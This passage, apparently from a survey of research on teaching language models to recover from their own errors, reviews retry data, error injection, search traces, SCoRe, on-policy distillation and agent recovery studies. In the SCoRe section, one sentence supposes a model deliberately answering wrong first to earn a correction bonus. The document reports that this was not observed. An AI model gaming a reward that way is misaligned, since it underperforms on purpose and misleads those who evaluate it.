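Even so, pretraining on ordinary text gives models some ability to recover. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), the company Essential AI tested 40 saved versions of OLMo-2, an open family of language models, from different points in pretraining. It gave each version a problem, reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and the word "Wait", then had the model continue the text. After 198 billion tokens of pretraining, one version continued with "we forgot the cow!", identifying something the earlier reasoning had left out.

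Six problem sets gave 240 combinations of model version and problem set. The tested version recovered at least once in 231 combinations when another model had inserted the errors, and in 154 when the wrong reasoning was its own. One recovery is a low standard, and the two figures are hard to compare because the second test used only questions that every tested version of the same size had got wrong.

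As pretraining computing power increased, models improved more steadily at noticing their own errors than at fixing them. On school mathematics problems, the logarithm of that computing power had a correlation of 0.75 with how often a model openly questioned its earlier reasoning, but only 0.26 with how often it then got the right answer. The researchers were surprised to find so much self-questioning in models trained on web text, and they did not identify which documents it came from.

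### Adding mistakes to pretraining data

Ye and colleagues added mistakes to the pretraining data, which is probably the closest textual counterpart to the noise injection used in robotics. They trained models from scratch on program-generated, school-style word problems. Each problem asks for a quantity that depends on others, such as the number of backpacks in a school, and each step of the solution works out one quantity. The arithmetic is simple, so the main way to fail is to start on a quantity before working out everything it depends on.

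Before each correct step, the software inserted a mistake with probability p. It wrote the start of a step that was not yet possible, then a marker meaning "go back", then the correct step. Ye and colleagues call the result *retry data*. All models were trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more mistakes in their data were trained on fewer problems.

The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations in the medium set and up to 21 in the hard set. The table shows their accuracy on the longest test problems, with 23 and 32 operations, when the question came after the description. The last column gives their average accuracy on all the tests, including shorter problems and problems that began with the question.

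| Chance of an inserted mistake (p) | Medium set, 23 operations | Hard set, 32 operations | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| 0.05 | 83.9% | 86.9% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 87.2% | 94.9% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 93.9% | 97.5% |

Despite training on so many mistakes, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average with p at 0.2, even on long problems. With p at 0.5, they went back two to four times, but the finished solutions still contained almost no unnecessary steps.

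### Why the models did not learn to make mistakes

Pomerleau had worried that a network trained on a driver's deliberate swerves would learn to swerve. One precaution is to *mask* the mistakes, or leave them out of the training loss, so that the model reads them but doesn't learn to produce them. Ye and colleagues found that masking reduced the number of retries but made little difference to accuracy. With p at 0.5, average accuracy was 97.7 percent with masking and 97.5 percent without.

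The paper attributes the model's ability to avoid repeating mistakes in its training data to how it chooses its words. With p at 0.2, the next step in the data is correct 80 percent of the time. Even with p at 0.5, there may be two correct next steps and eight wrong ones. Each correct step then has a probability of 25 percent and each wrong one about 6 percent, so a model that picks the likeliest continuation picks a correct step. A model that sampled words in proportion to their probabilities would reproduce the mistakes about as often as they appear in the data.

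A driving network trained on squared error has no such protection, because it outputs an average of the steering angles it has seen in similar situations. If half of those angles come from swerves, they shift the average. In retry data, a retraction also follows each mistake immediately, so a model that copies a mistake wastes only a few words.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from recovery. On the 23-operation problems, raising p from 0 to 0.2 led to about 14 more correct answers per 100 problems. The model went back fewer than 30 times per 100 problems, which could account for all 14 extra correct answers. But each retraction in the training data also marks a quantity that wasn't ready yet, so the model may have learned to avoid some mistakes.

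Results with a simpler version of the data suggest that training on mistakes helps partly by preventing them. To make this version, the software inserted the opening of a random later step from the correct solution too early, without checking whether the step was impossible at that point. With p at 0.1, average accuracy was 95.5 percent, slightly better than with true mistakes at the same rate. Ye and colleagues think training on this data makes models less likely to skip steps. But with p at 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.6 percent, far below the 91.8 percent of the model trained without mistakes. Some of the retracted steps were valid, which may have lowered accuracy when there were so many of them.

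### Can retry data come later?

A model pretrained only on correct solutions already carries some information about its mistakes. Ye and colleagues trained a small detector on such a model's internal activations to predict whether a quantity was ready to compute. The detector was 99 percent accurate overall, but it caught only about 60 percent of the steps where the model had gone wrong. When it flagged an error, the software deleted the sentence and had the model try again. This raised accuracy on the 23-operation problems from about 78 to 80 percent, much less than retry data did. Repeating a step doesn't help much if the model tends to make the same mistake again.

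They then took the model pretrained on correct solutions and fine-tuned it on retry data with p = 0.2. They used LoRA, a common *parameter-efficient* method that freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 91.8% |
| Then LoRA on retry data, smallest version | 85.2% |
| Then LoRA on retry data, best version, mistakes masked | 92.9% |
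| Then retry data, updating all weights | 96.9% |
| Retry data from the start | 96.2% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that correction data belongs in pretraining, and they strongly discourage trying to add the skill by fine-tuning. Their results are better evidence against small updates than against updates made after pretraining. Updating all the weights worked well, although that model trained on twice as many tokens in total as the one in the last row. A model given the same total amount of retry data from the start did about as well.

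The experiment's text is also far simpler than ordinary writing. It contains one main kind of mistake, always followed immediately by the same retraction marker. In a real proof, the author may discover on page four that the method chosen on page one can't work, and then have to decide how much of the proof to keep.

### Inserted mistakes and a model's own

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, had less success with a similar idea. They fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. One fifth of the training solutions contained one to four inserted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They masked the errors so that the models would not be trained to produce them. Compared with fine-tuning on clean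 solutions, this improved multiplication by less than five percentage points. It improved Sudoku by about ten points for two of the models and not at all for the third.

The models had learned to recover, but mainly from inserted errors. On Sudoku, one model recognised 94 percent of inserted errors but only 8 percent of natural errors, which came from a version of itself trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, it corrected 99 percent of inserted errors and 40 percent of natural ones. When a model recognised a mistake but didn't fix it, it almost always repeated the wrong step.

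The inserted errors resembled natural ones. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues collected 100 of each model's natural errors and sampled 10,000 artificial errors for each. At least 95 percent of the natural errors matched an artificial one digit for digit. The two kinds differed in where they occurred. The software placed errors at random, often in steps that the model would have got right, so the wrong number conflicted with the model's own calculation. A natural error agrees with that calculation, which would explain why the model does not correct it.

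DAgger avoids this problem in driving by taking its examples from states the learner reached. The problem may have mattered less for Ye and colleagues because starting on a quantity too early is easier to recognize as a mistake once the quantity's name is on the page. The difficulty of checking can't be the whole explanation, though. Checking a multiplication is about as hard as doing it, but checking a Sudoku move is easy, and the models still missed most of their own Sudoku errors. Reinforcement learning seems to make better use of inserted errors. When Nam and colleagues used inserted errors in reinforcement learning, accuracy after an earlier wrong answer was 43 percent higher, in relative terms, than with the same training without them.

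Training data could also record the writing process. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) trained small language models that can move a cursor and delete words as well as add them. In one version, some training sequences included a mistake, in which a nearby word from the same text was typed, deleted and replaced with the right one. The resulting models deleted an accidental repetition 85 to 87 percent of the time and a correct word only 1 to 4 percent of the time. They rarely caught a wrong word that was plausible. The typing sequences were artificial, but recordings of real keystrokes would include the mistakes that writers make and then remove.

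### Searches with dead ends

Solving a puzzle often involves trying ideas that don't work. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared training on finished solutions with training on the whole search. The puzzles came from Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. In one example, the target is 18 and the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44. The finished solution takes three steps: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, and 98 − 80 = 18. The search record contains 31 calculations. It lists five possible first moves and five continuations of each, then returns to one of those continuations and reaches 18 by a different route.

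"Stream of Search" compares two models with 250 million parameters, trained from scratch on the same 500,000 puzzles. The first saw only the shortest correct solutions. The second saw searches by simple programs, and only 57 percent of those searches found an answer. The model trained on searches solved 51.27 percent of new puzzles, while the model trained on correct solutions solved 25.73 percent, despite having seen almost twice as many right answers. After further training that rewarded success, the search model also solved about 36 percent of a sample of training puzzles on which the original search had failed.

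This comparison doesn't isolate recovery, because the search model can try many combinations in a single answer while the direct model has to get it right the first time. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin and Alvarez-Melis (2025) gave both kinds of model the same amount of computing, letting the direct model make many separate attempts and keeping the best one. Separate attempts did better than searching with backtracking on Countdown but worse on Sudoku. The researchers found that training on fixed search records can lock a model into a poor strategy, and that having to write out every step can discourage reasoning that the model could do without words.

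The search programs reach dead ends but never make arithmetic errors, so their records show how to abandon an unpromising idea but not how to notice a mistake in arithmetic. The search model averaged about two arithmetic errors per puzzle and had seen no examples of correcting them.

### Why some models gain more from reinforcement learning

The amount of backtracking a model learns in pretraining may affect how much it can improve later. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size on the game Countdown, using the same reinforcement learning for both. Both started out poor at it, but by the end Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30 percent.

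Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever appears in successful attempts, so it has little backtracking to strengthen if a model never backtracks. To test this explanation, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on a small set of example solutions that included backtracking. After the same reinforcement learning, it matched or outperformed Qwen. When the examples instead contained meaningless placeholder text, to control for the extra length, Llama scored 30 to 35 percent.

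Examples that backtracked but ended in wrong answers worked just as well as those with right answers. This suggests that the habit of backtracking mattered more for Llama than having correct solutions to copy. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) studies the effect of wrong examples on a larger scale, with 360 mixtures of corrupted reasoning and answers.

Gandhi and colleagues then looked for these habits in pretraining data. They used a larger language model to classify 200,000 documents sampled from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages, and found that backtracking and checking were infrequent even there. They selected two sets of documents from OpenWebMath, one with these habits and one with almost none, and had a model rewrite both in the same format of question, thoughts and answer. Each set had 8.3 million tokens, which is tiny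 for pretraining.

After further training on the first set, followed by the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen, but it improved little when the second set was used instead. Web text therefore contains usable examples of backtracking, though here a classifier had to find them and a language model had to rewrite them. The rewriting model may have added some habits that weren't in the original text, and the researchers measured the benefit only on Countdown, a game that rewards trying many combinations.

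Later work generally agrees that the ability exists before reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews evidence that pretrained models can already backtrack and check their work, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches them when to do so. It cites a finding that starting Qwen3's answer with a short cue such as "Alright" gives much of the improvement that reinforcement learning does. This resembles the effect of "Wait" in Tsui's experiments.

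### Corrections in mid-training

Developers now often add a stage called *mid-training*, in which a pretrained model continues to predict text from a smaller, selected collection before fine-tuning. For software engineering, that collection can include code histories, which contain corrections. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) argues that pull requests are ideal for this because they link a person's stated aim with the changes that achieved it across many files.

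*daVinci-Dev* (2026) uses two kinds of data. The first, 68.6 billion tokens, reconstructs the work behind real pull requests from the original files and the later changes. The second, 3.1 billion tokens, records a model working on tasks taken from pull requests, with real test results and error messages. This second kind is closer to DAgger because the failures come from a model's own attempts, but the feedback comes from software instead of an expert. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the resulting models did better than those from an earlier method that used about twice as much mid-training data. The scores depend on everything the models learned about programming, so they don't show how much the examples of recovery contributed.

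Other researchers try to restore the thinking that writers left out. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) adds generated thoughts to ordinary text for mid-training, then uses reinforcement learning before the usual post-training. For Llama3-8B, this reinforcement learning led to higher rewards later. For Qwen3-8B, mid-training on text lowered average accuracy, with or without the added thoughts, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 36.6 percent, slightly above the original 35.7 percent. Thoughts written to fit a finished text may also leave out the writer's mistakes, because the model that generates them can already see what comes next.

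Getting better at predicting corrections doesn't guarantee that a model will make them. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes a small pilot in which a teacher model that could see the right answer wrote corrections to a student model's errors. As the student trained on more of the corrections that a checker had confirmed, it predicted corrections to unfamiliar problems more accurately. But when it had to continue from an error on its own, it reached the right answer less often than a student trained without the corrections. The pilot tested only 20 to 25 held-out questions per model, too few to measure the size of the effect.

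## Can corrective fine-tuning add recovery after pretraining?

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further before releasing it, using example answers, another model's scores or rewards for success. This *corrective fine-tuning* could teach the model the recovery skills that pretraining text leaves out, as long as it includes situations that follow the model's own mistakes.

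*Supervised fine-tuning*, the simplest kind, usually doesn't cover the model's own mistakes. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by a stronger model, and train the model to predict each token of an answer from the tokens before it. This is behavioral cloning again, with whoever wrote the answers as the expert. Even if the model would have written a wrong number in line two, the training text continues from the right one. In a position paper, *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that such training treats every earlier step as correct, so the model never learns to recover. "Never" is too strong when the answers include corrections. Tsui's reasoning traces, for example, made a model correct itself more often.

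But training on corrections is still cloning, so it matters whose mistakes are being corrected. Suppose one model often fails to carry a digit, and a stronger model corrects its work. A student trained on these corrections learns what to do after a missed carry, which helps little if the student carries reliably but misreads questions.

Wu and colleagues' models learned to correct inserted errors but not their own. The researchers had borrowed their method from work on self-driving cars. A car trained by imitation drifted until it straddled the lane boundary, and its engineers fixed this by shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the car to steer back.

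*Reflective Recovery* (2026) starts from the model's own wrong openings instead of inserted errors. It takes a solution that has gone wrong, adds a continuation that recovers, and trains only on the continuation:

loss = −Σ log P(next token of the continuation | problem, wrong opening, continuation so far)

Corrective fine-tuning includes the model's mistake in its context without training the model to produce it. But a fixed collection of mistakes goes out of date, because training changes which mistakes the model makes.

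### Two answers to the same problem

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition mathematics problems twice. After the first answer, they told the model that there might be an error and asked it to correct any error, without revealing whether the answer was right.

The team tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. One, called STaR, trained the model only on attempts in which it had corrected a wrong answer. The other trained it on its own wrong answers paired with right answers to the same problems. The last row of the table shows SCoRe, the team's reinforcement learning method.

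| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections only | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of two right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

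Without training, a second try lowered the model's accuracy, because it changed more than three right answers to wrong ones for each wrong answer it fixed. Training on successful corrections didn't help, since every example showed an answer that needed changing. Training on pairs of wrong and right answers mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone. When the training data also included pairs of two right answers, the model didn't change any answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

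Kumar and colleagues found two separate causes, one of which was covariate shift. As supervised training on the paired answers went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own new ones. Programming tests showed the same gap. After supervised training, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8 percent of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3 percent and close to SCoRe's 60.6 percent. But when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1 to 54.3 percent.

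The other cause was what they call *behavior collapse*, in which the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then repeat it with few or no changes. Training on the model's own current mistakes does not prevent this. When the team applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the second answer, both answers improved but the difference between them did not grow. On the training problems, getting the answer right at once earns as much reward as correcting it later, so the reward does not favor learning to correct.

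SCoRe makes correction the more attractive option in two stages. In stage one, the model earns a reward only for its second answer, with a strong penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. It can't do well by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to change it. In stage two, both answers earn rewards, and a bonus depends on the change between them:

total reward = r₁ + r₂ + α · (r₂ − r₁)

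Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. If α is 2, a successful correction scores 3, two right answers score 2, two wrong answers score 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one scores −1. If training credited this total to the first answer, a model could score highest by deliberately getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it. The results show no sign of that, as accuracy on first answers rose from 52.6 to 60.0 percent.

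Before training, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points from its first answer to its second. After training, it rose by 4.4 points, which gives the paper's headline gain of 15.6 points. Of that gain, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems on which the model fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6 to 5.8 percent, but it also had fewer wrong answers to fix. It corrected 14.5 percent of its wrong first answers, up from just under 10 percent before training.

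The gain in recovery was clearer in programming. After being trained with SCoRe on one set of problems and tested on another, the model wrote a correct program 52.4 percent of the time on its first attempt and 64.6 percent on its second. It repaired a wrong program on 15.2 percent of problems, about twice the original model's 7.9 percent.

Both stages contributed. On the mathematics problems, removing stage one cut the gain from the first answer to the second from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6. A model trained only to give one good answer scored 2.4 points lower on its second answer than on its first. Kumar and colleagues trained for a single round of correction, so their results don't show whether further rounds would help.

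### Correction inside a single answer

SCoRe's model corrected its answer after being prompted to, while the thinking models described earlier correct themselves within a single long answer. Developers train thinking models by reinforcement learning, using software to check the final result. Wu and colleagues describe this training as the dominant way of getting models to reason, and note that the models begin to check and revise their work without being separately trained to.

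This training gives the model practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Any mistakes in an attempt come from the current version of the model, and the attempt is rewarded only if the model still reaches the right result. The experiments on planted errors are consistent with this training helping, since thinking models usually recovered more often than other models. But thinking models still often did worse after reading a wrong draft of the solution they were working on.

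The reasons for the improvement are unclear. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that several methods, including reinforcement learning, improve self-correction in practice, but that none comes with a formal explanation of why producing a token should make a model less able to detect an error in it.

A reward at the end of an answer also carries little information. If a model writes 5,000 tokens and gets the wrong result, the reward doesn't identify which line was wrong. If every attempt at a problem fails, methods that compare attempts get no training signal. A model that recovers successfully once in 100 attempts has about an 8 percent chance of doing so at least once in a group of eight.

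### Scoring every token

*On-policy distillation* provides more detailed feedback. A stronger model, the teacher, scores each token the student wrote, as a chess coach might grade every move of a beginner's game. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) names DAgger as an inspiration, because in both methods an expert judges states that the learner reached. The method works as follows:

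1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates, at each position, the probability it would have given to the token the student wrote.
3. Each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with negative scores less likely and those with positive scores more likely.
5. The student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

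Suppose the problem is (4 + 3) × 5 − 2, and the student writes "4 + 3 = 7. 7 × 5 = 30. 30 − 2 = 28." The table gives invented but plausible probabilities for the four numbers that the student worked out or copied.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, the sum | 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| 30, the wrong product | 0.60 | 0.001 | −6.4 |
| 30, copied into the next line | 0.97 | 0.90 | −0.07 |
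| 28, the wrong final answer | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |

Nearly all the penalty falls on the wrong product. The final answer is also wrong, but its score is close to zero because the teacher would also have written 28 after "30 − 2 =". Thinking Machines Lab found the same pattern in a real example. The student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic and didn't account for melting. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong answer at the end.

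Averaged over the student's own answers, the negative of the score is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure that DART used to compare trajectories:

average of [log student's probability − log teacher's probability]

This divergence is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's in every state the student reaches. Researchers call it the *reverse* divergence because it averages over tokens sampled from the student, whereas the *forward* divergence averages over tokens the teacher would write.

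In the worked example, the penalty on the wrong product teaches the student to avoid the mistake. Whether the student also learns to recover from it depends on what the teacher would do after "7 × 5 = 30". If the teacher would carry on as the student did, the copied 30 gets almost no penalty, as in the table. If the teacher would stop to correct the product half the time, it might give the copied 30 a probability of only 0.45, for a score of −0.77. So only a teacher without the blind spot Tsui measured gives the student a signal to stop. Even then, the teacher scores only the tokens the student writes, so no update can reward "Wait" if the student never writes it.

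### What on-policy distillation costs

Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on another model's answers to 400,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model scored 60 percent on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 percent with about 150 updates and 77,000 prompts.

The company extrapolated from the supervised fine-tuning trend and estimated that fine-tuning would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70 percent. On-policy distillation needed about a ninth of the computation estimated for fine-tuning, or a thirtieth if that estimate includes generating the teacher's example answers. Nobody ran the larger fine-tuning to check these ratios.

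The Qwen team had already compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0 to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised the same model's score to 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU hours, not counting the time needed to make the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab attributes the difference to the amount of feedback, which is fixed for each answer in reinforcement learning but grows with the number of tokens in distillation. When the company trained a teacher by reinforcement learning and then distilled it back into the original model, distillation matched the teacher with 50 to 100 times less computation.

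A further experiment suggests that examples must come from the current version of the student. The company fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers sampled from the model itself, which in principle should change nothing, but its ability to follow instructions got worse at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that each small batch of examples changes the model slightly, so the remaining examples no longer come from the current model.

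All these scores measure whether the final answer or behavior was right. None of the experiments distinguishes mistakes the student learned to avoid from mistakes it learned to repair.

### An expert who sometimes slips

The success of on-policy distillation is puzzling given the theory. Foster, Block and Misra's horizon-free result implies that cloning with logarithmic loss is as good as any method in the worst case, if the learner can represent the expert. On-policy distillation could do better because the student can't represent the teacher, but it also beats supervised fine-tuning when the two have the same design. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, that the expert makes mistakes.

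In their model, the expert that the learner can observe is a mixture:

observed expert = (1 − η) · clean expert + η · noise

At each step, the observed expert takes an action from the noise with probability η. The learner wants to do as well as the clean expert, whom it never sees. To get within a fixed distance of the clean expert by learning from recordings, the number of recordings it needs is proportional to

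(1 − η)^−(H+2)

where H is the horizon. With η at 0.01 and H at 1,000, this factor is about 24,000. If 1,000 recordings of a clean expert would be enough, the bound for one who slips on 1 percent of steps is about 24 million. At a horizon of 100, the factor is only 2.8. It is also about 2.7 at a horizon of 1,000 if the expert slips once in 1,000 steps, so the trouble starts when the expert makes more than about one slip per run.

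The exponent arises because one slip affects the rest of a recording. If a route has 1,000 forks and any wrong turn leads into a different part of the country, the student can learn what the expert does at the last fork only from a recording with no wrong turns. With a slip rate of 1 percent per fork, only about one recording in 23,000 qualifies. The others contain many correct directions for places the student should never be.

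Asking the expert about the states the student reaches avoids this. The student drives, and at each fork the expert says which way to go, slipping 1 percent of the time. But the student doesn't act on the answer during the drive, so a slip at fork 10 makes one label wrong and has no effect on fork 11. The factor falls to (1 − η)^−2, or about 1.02. Random slips then average out over many answers, like other random label errors.

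The small factor relates the student's distance from the clean expert to its disagreement with the noisy one in the states the student reaches. It depends on a technical condition that always holds if the clean expert and the student each have one fixed action per state. A general algorithm for finding such a student may still need a number of runs that grows with H², which is far better than exponential growth. Much of the theory also assumes that the noise's behavior is known. When it is unknown, Sriraman and colleagues require a clean expert with one right action in each state, and noise that is not too frequent and doesn't concentrate on particular wrong actions. The method can't detect a teacher's habitual error because it can't distinguish the error from what the teacher intended.

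### Testing the noisy teacher

Sriraman and colleagues first tested their idea on a small transformer that adds 31 numbers, writing down the running total after each one. Each total is written *modulo 7*, as the remainder after division by 7. At each step, the noisy teacher had a 20 percent chance of writing a random digit, and after its first wrong total it wrote only random digits. A random digit is right one time in seven, so about three recordings in 1,000 contained no error.

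With a clean teacher, most methods learned the task, and supervised fine-tuning was fastest. With the noisy teacher, supervised fine-tuning learned nothing, nor did standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million interactions. Two modified versions, in which the student always wrote its most probable token instead of sampling when generating answers, reached perfect accuracy. The student also chooses tokens this way in use, and doing so keeps random choices from taking it into states where the teacher provides no useful guidance.

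The other test used school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The teacher was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, and the student had 270 million. With ordinary sampling, the teacher solved 59.89 percent of the problems. For the noisy condition, the researchers raised its *temperature*, a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely, until it solved none. The student then learned only with the method that combined non-random answers and the reverse divergence. A student can learn from a teacher that solves no problems because a high temperature makes the teacher's top token less likely, but that token remains more likely than any other.

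These results support the modified method more than they explain the success of the standard one. With noisy teachers, standard on-policy distillation failed as completely as supervised fine-tuning. It beat supervised fine-tuning with the clean mathematics teacher, but the student was much smaller than that teacher and may have been unable to represent it. The addition test also doesn't measure recovery. Once a total is wrong, the noisy teacher's feedback is random by design, so the student can learn only to avoid errors.

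### Why noise injection still works

The theorem may seem to conflict with the success of noise injection, but the two cases differ in what the recording contains.

| Training data | Action that determines the next state | Action used as the label |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of a noisy expert | The noisy action | The noisy action |
| Noise injection | The noisy action | The action the expert intended |
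| Questions about the student's states | The student's action | The expert's answer, which may be noisy |

With noise injection, every label is correct, which made a large difference in Zhang and colleagues' test with a simulated runner. The tasks also differ in that a disturbed driver steers back to the lane, so the rest of the recording remains useful, whereas the theorem's worst-case task allows no recovery after a mistake.

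Both cases occur in text. A solution with an uncorrected slip is like a recording of the noisy expert, because the wrong line is a training target and everything after it depends on the error. If the writer retracts the wrong line, the solution is closer to noise injection, particularly if training leaves that line out of the loss.

### Recovery turns for agents

Language models increasingly work as *agents*, which carry out a task over many turns by taking actions and reading the results. *PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied where agents go wrong in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a household with tasks such as heating an egg. ALFWorld's software can calculate the shortest way to finish a task from any state, so the researchers could find every action that made the remaining task longer or impossible. They call such an action a *pivotal mistake*.

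Three Qwen3 models each attempted 140 tasks. Of the 262 failed attempts, 155 contained a pivotal mistake. The first such mistake typically came between turns 8 and 12 of the 30 allowed, and the models then spent an average of 18 to 21 more turns without recovering.

For the smallest model, they then replayed the 72 failures of this kind from the mistake onward, with different kinds of help.

| Help given | Success rate |
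|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| A new attempt at the same turn | 7% |
| The right action at one randomly chosen later turn | 17% |
| The right action in place of the mistake | 59% |
| Mistake kept, right action for the next two turns | 58% |

Two turns of guidance after the mistake helped about as much as preventing it. In the earlier theory's terms, many of these mistakes are highly recoverable, and the model fails because it doesn't know how to recover.

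On-policy distillation did little about this. After 120 updates, the share of held-out tasks that ended in failure fell from 79 to 56 percent, but failures that followed a pivotal mistake fell only from 51 to 49 percent. At the pivotal turns from the earlier failures, the typical probability of repeating the mistake dropped from 0.999 to less than one in 100,000. Yet the right action never reached a probability of 1 percent, because most of the probability moved to other wrong actions. This is the limit described above, that updates on the student's own output can suppress an action but can't promote one the student never takes. The teacher in this test was a copy of the student with extra information, so a stronger teacher might have done better.

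He and colleagues' method, PivotOPD, adds the missing examples. After each attempt, a teacher model reads the whole record, including whether the attempt succeeded, and picks out turns where the student may have gone wrong. For each one, it names a better action. Training then has two parts:

- **Prevention:** A copy of the student receives the better action as a hint, and its probabilities serve as the target for scoring what the student wrote at that turn.
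- **Recovery:** The mistake stays in place, and the teacher names a good action for the next turn or two. The hinted copy writes a response leading to that action, and the student trains to produce this response without the hint.

The recovery part uses the forward divergence, so it can raise the probability of actions that the student almost never takes. In one example, the agent picks up a tomato when the task calls for an egg. The untrained model puts the tomato in the microwave and never finds the egg, while the trained model sets the tomato aside and fetches the egg.

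When He and colleagues replayed the 72 mistakes with the trained model, it recovered about nine times as often as the untrained model and more than three times as often as a model trained with standard distillation. Its recovery rate was 26.9 percentage points higher than with the prevention part alone, which is direct evidence that the recovery examples taught the model to recover.

The effect on overall success varied. A student with 1.7 billion parameters completed 73.7 percent of household tasks when trained with the full method, 72.5 percent with prevention alone, and 64.7 percent with recovery alone. A model that makes fewer mistakes needs to recover less often. In a simulated online shop, adding a single recovery turn raised the best validation score by 21.5 points. On real programming problems, PivotOPD raised a different model's success rate by 3.2 points, while standard distillation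 raised it by 0.2.

### Visited mistakes and invented ones

Generating a student's own mistakes takes time, so developers want to know whether invented ones are good enough. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*. When a question needs several passages, their learner finds one, adds it to the query and searches again, so a wrong passage stays in the query for every later search.

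Retrievers are usually trained only on histories of correct passages. When a retriever trained this way built its own histories on questions that needed four passages, 70 percent of them contained a wrong passage by the third search. Over all questions, it found a missing passage 67 percent of the time from a clean history and 28 percent of the time from one with a mistake. Some of this gap arises because mistakes happen more often on harder questions. To measure the effect of the mistakes themselves, the researchers deleted the wrong passages from a fixed set of histories, which raised the success rate from 20.8 to 32.1 percent.

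They then replaced half of the training histories with ones that contained synthetic mistakes, which were plausible wrong passages inserted in the same numbers as in the retriever's real histories. The label was always the earliest correct passage still missing. The table shows how often the first five results included every passage needed to answer the question.

| Half of the training histories | All passages found |
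|---|---|
| Correct passages only | 44.6% |
| Synthetic mistakes | 47.9% |
| Synthetic mistakes, new ones in each round | 47.1% |
| The retriever's own mistakes, collected once | 48.4% |
| The same collection, sampled anew in each round | 47.0% |
| Own mistakes, collected again in each round | 50.5% |

Training on synthetic mistakes gave about half of the full gain, and training on real mistakes collected once did little better. The rest of the gain came from collecting new mistakes as the retriever changed. Most of the improvement was in recovery. With clean histories, the success rate rose only from 67.0 to 69.0 percent, but it rose from 25.0 to 35.8 percent after one wrong passage and from 14.5 to 29.2 percent after two or more.

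The smaller differences in the table are uncertain because each row comes from a single training run tested on 1,000 questions. In five other runs, the retriever that kept collecting its own mistakes averaged 49.3 percent, compared with 50.5 in the table, which would reduce its lead over training on synthetic mistakes to 1.4 points. The advantage over training on correct passages alone is more certain.

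Synthetic mistakes helped more here than in Wu and colleagues' experiments with multiplication and Sudoku. One likely reason is that the retriever only has to find the next useful passage despite the wrong one, without recognizing its mistake. Wu and colleagues' models had to recognize their own mistakes, which is much harder to learn from errors that someone else chose.

### Who supplies the right continuation?

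In the retrieval study, the correct labels were already available because each training question came with a list of the passages needed to answer it. Few tasks come with such labels. Reinforcement learning, including SCoRe, needs a result that software can check, and the model must already succeed some of the time. Mathematics problems with known answers and programs with tests meet these conditions. For a legal opinion or a research plan, it may take years to find out whether it was right.

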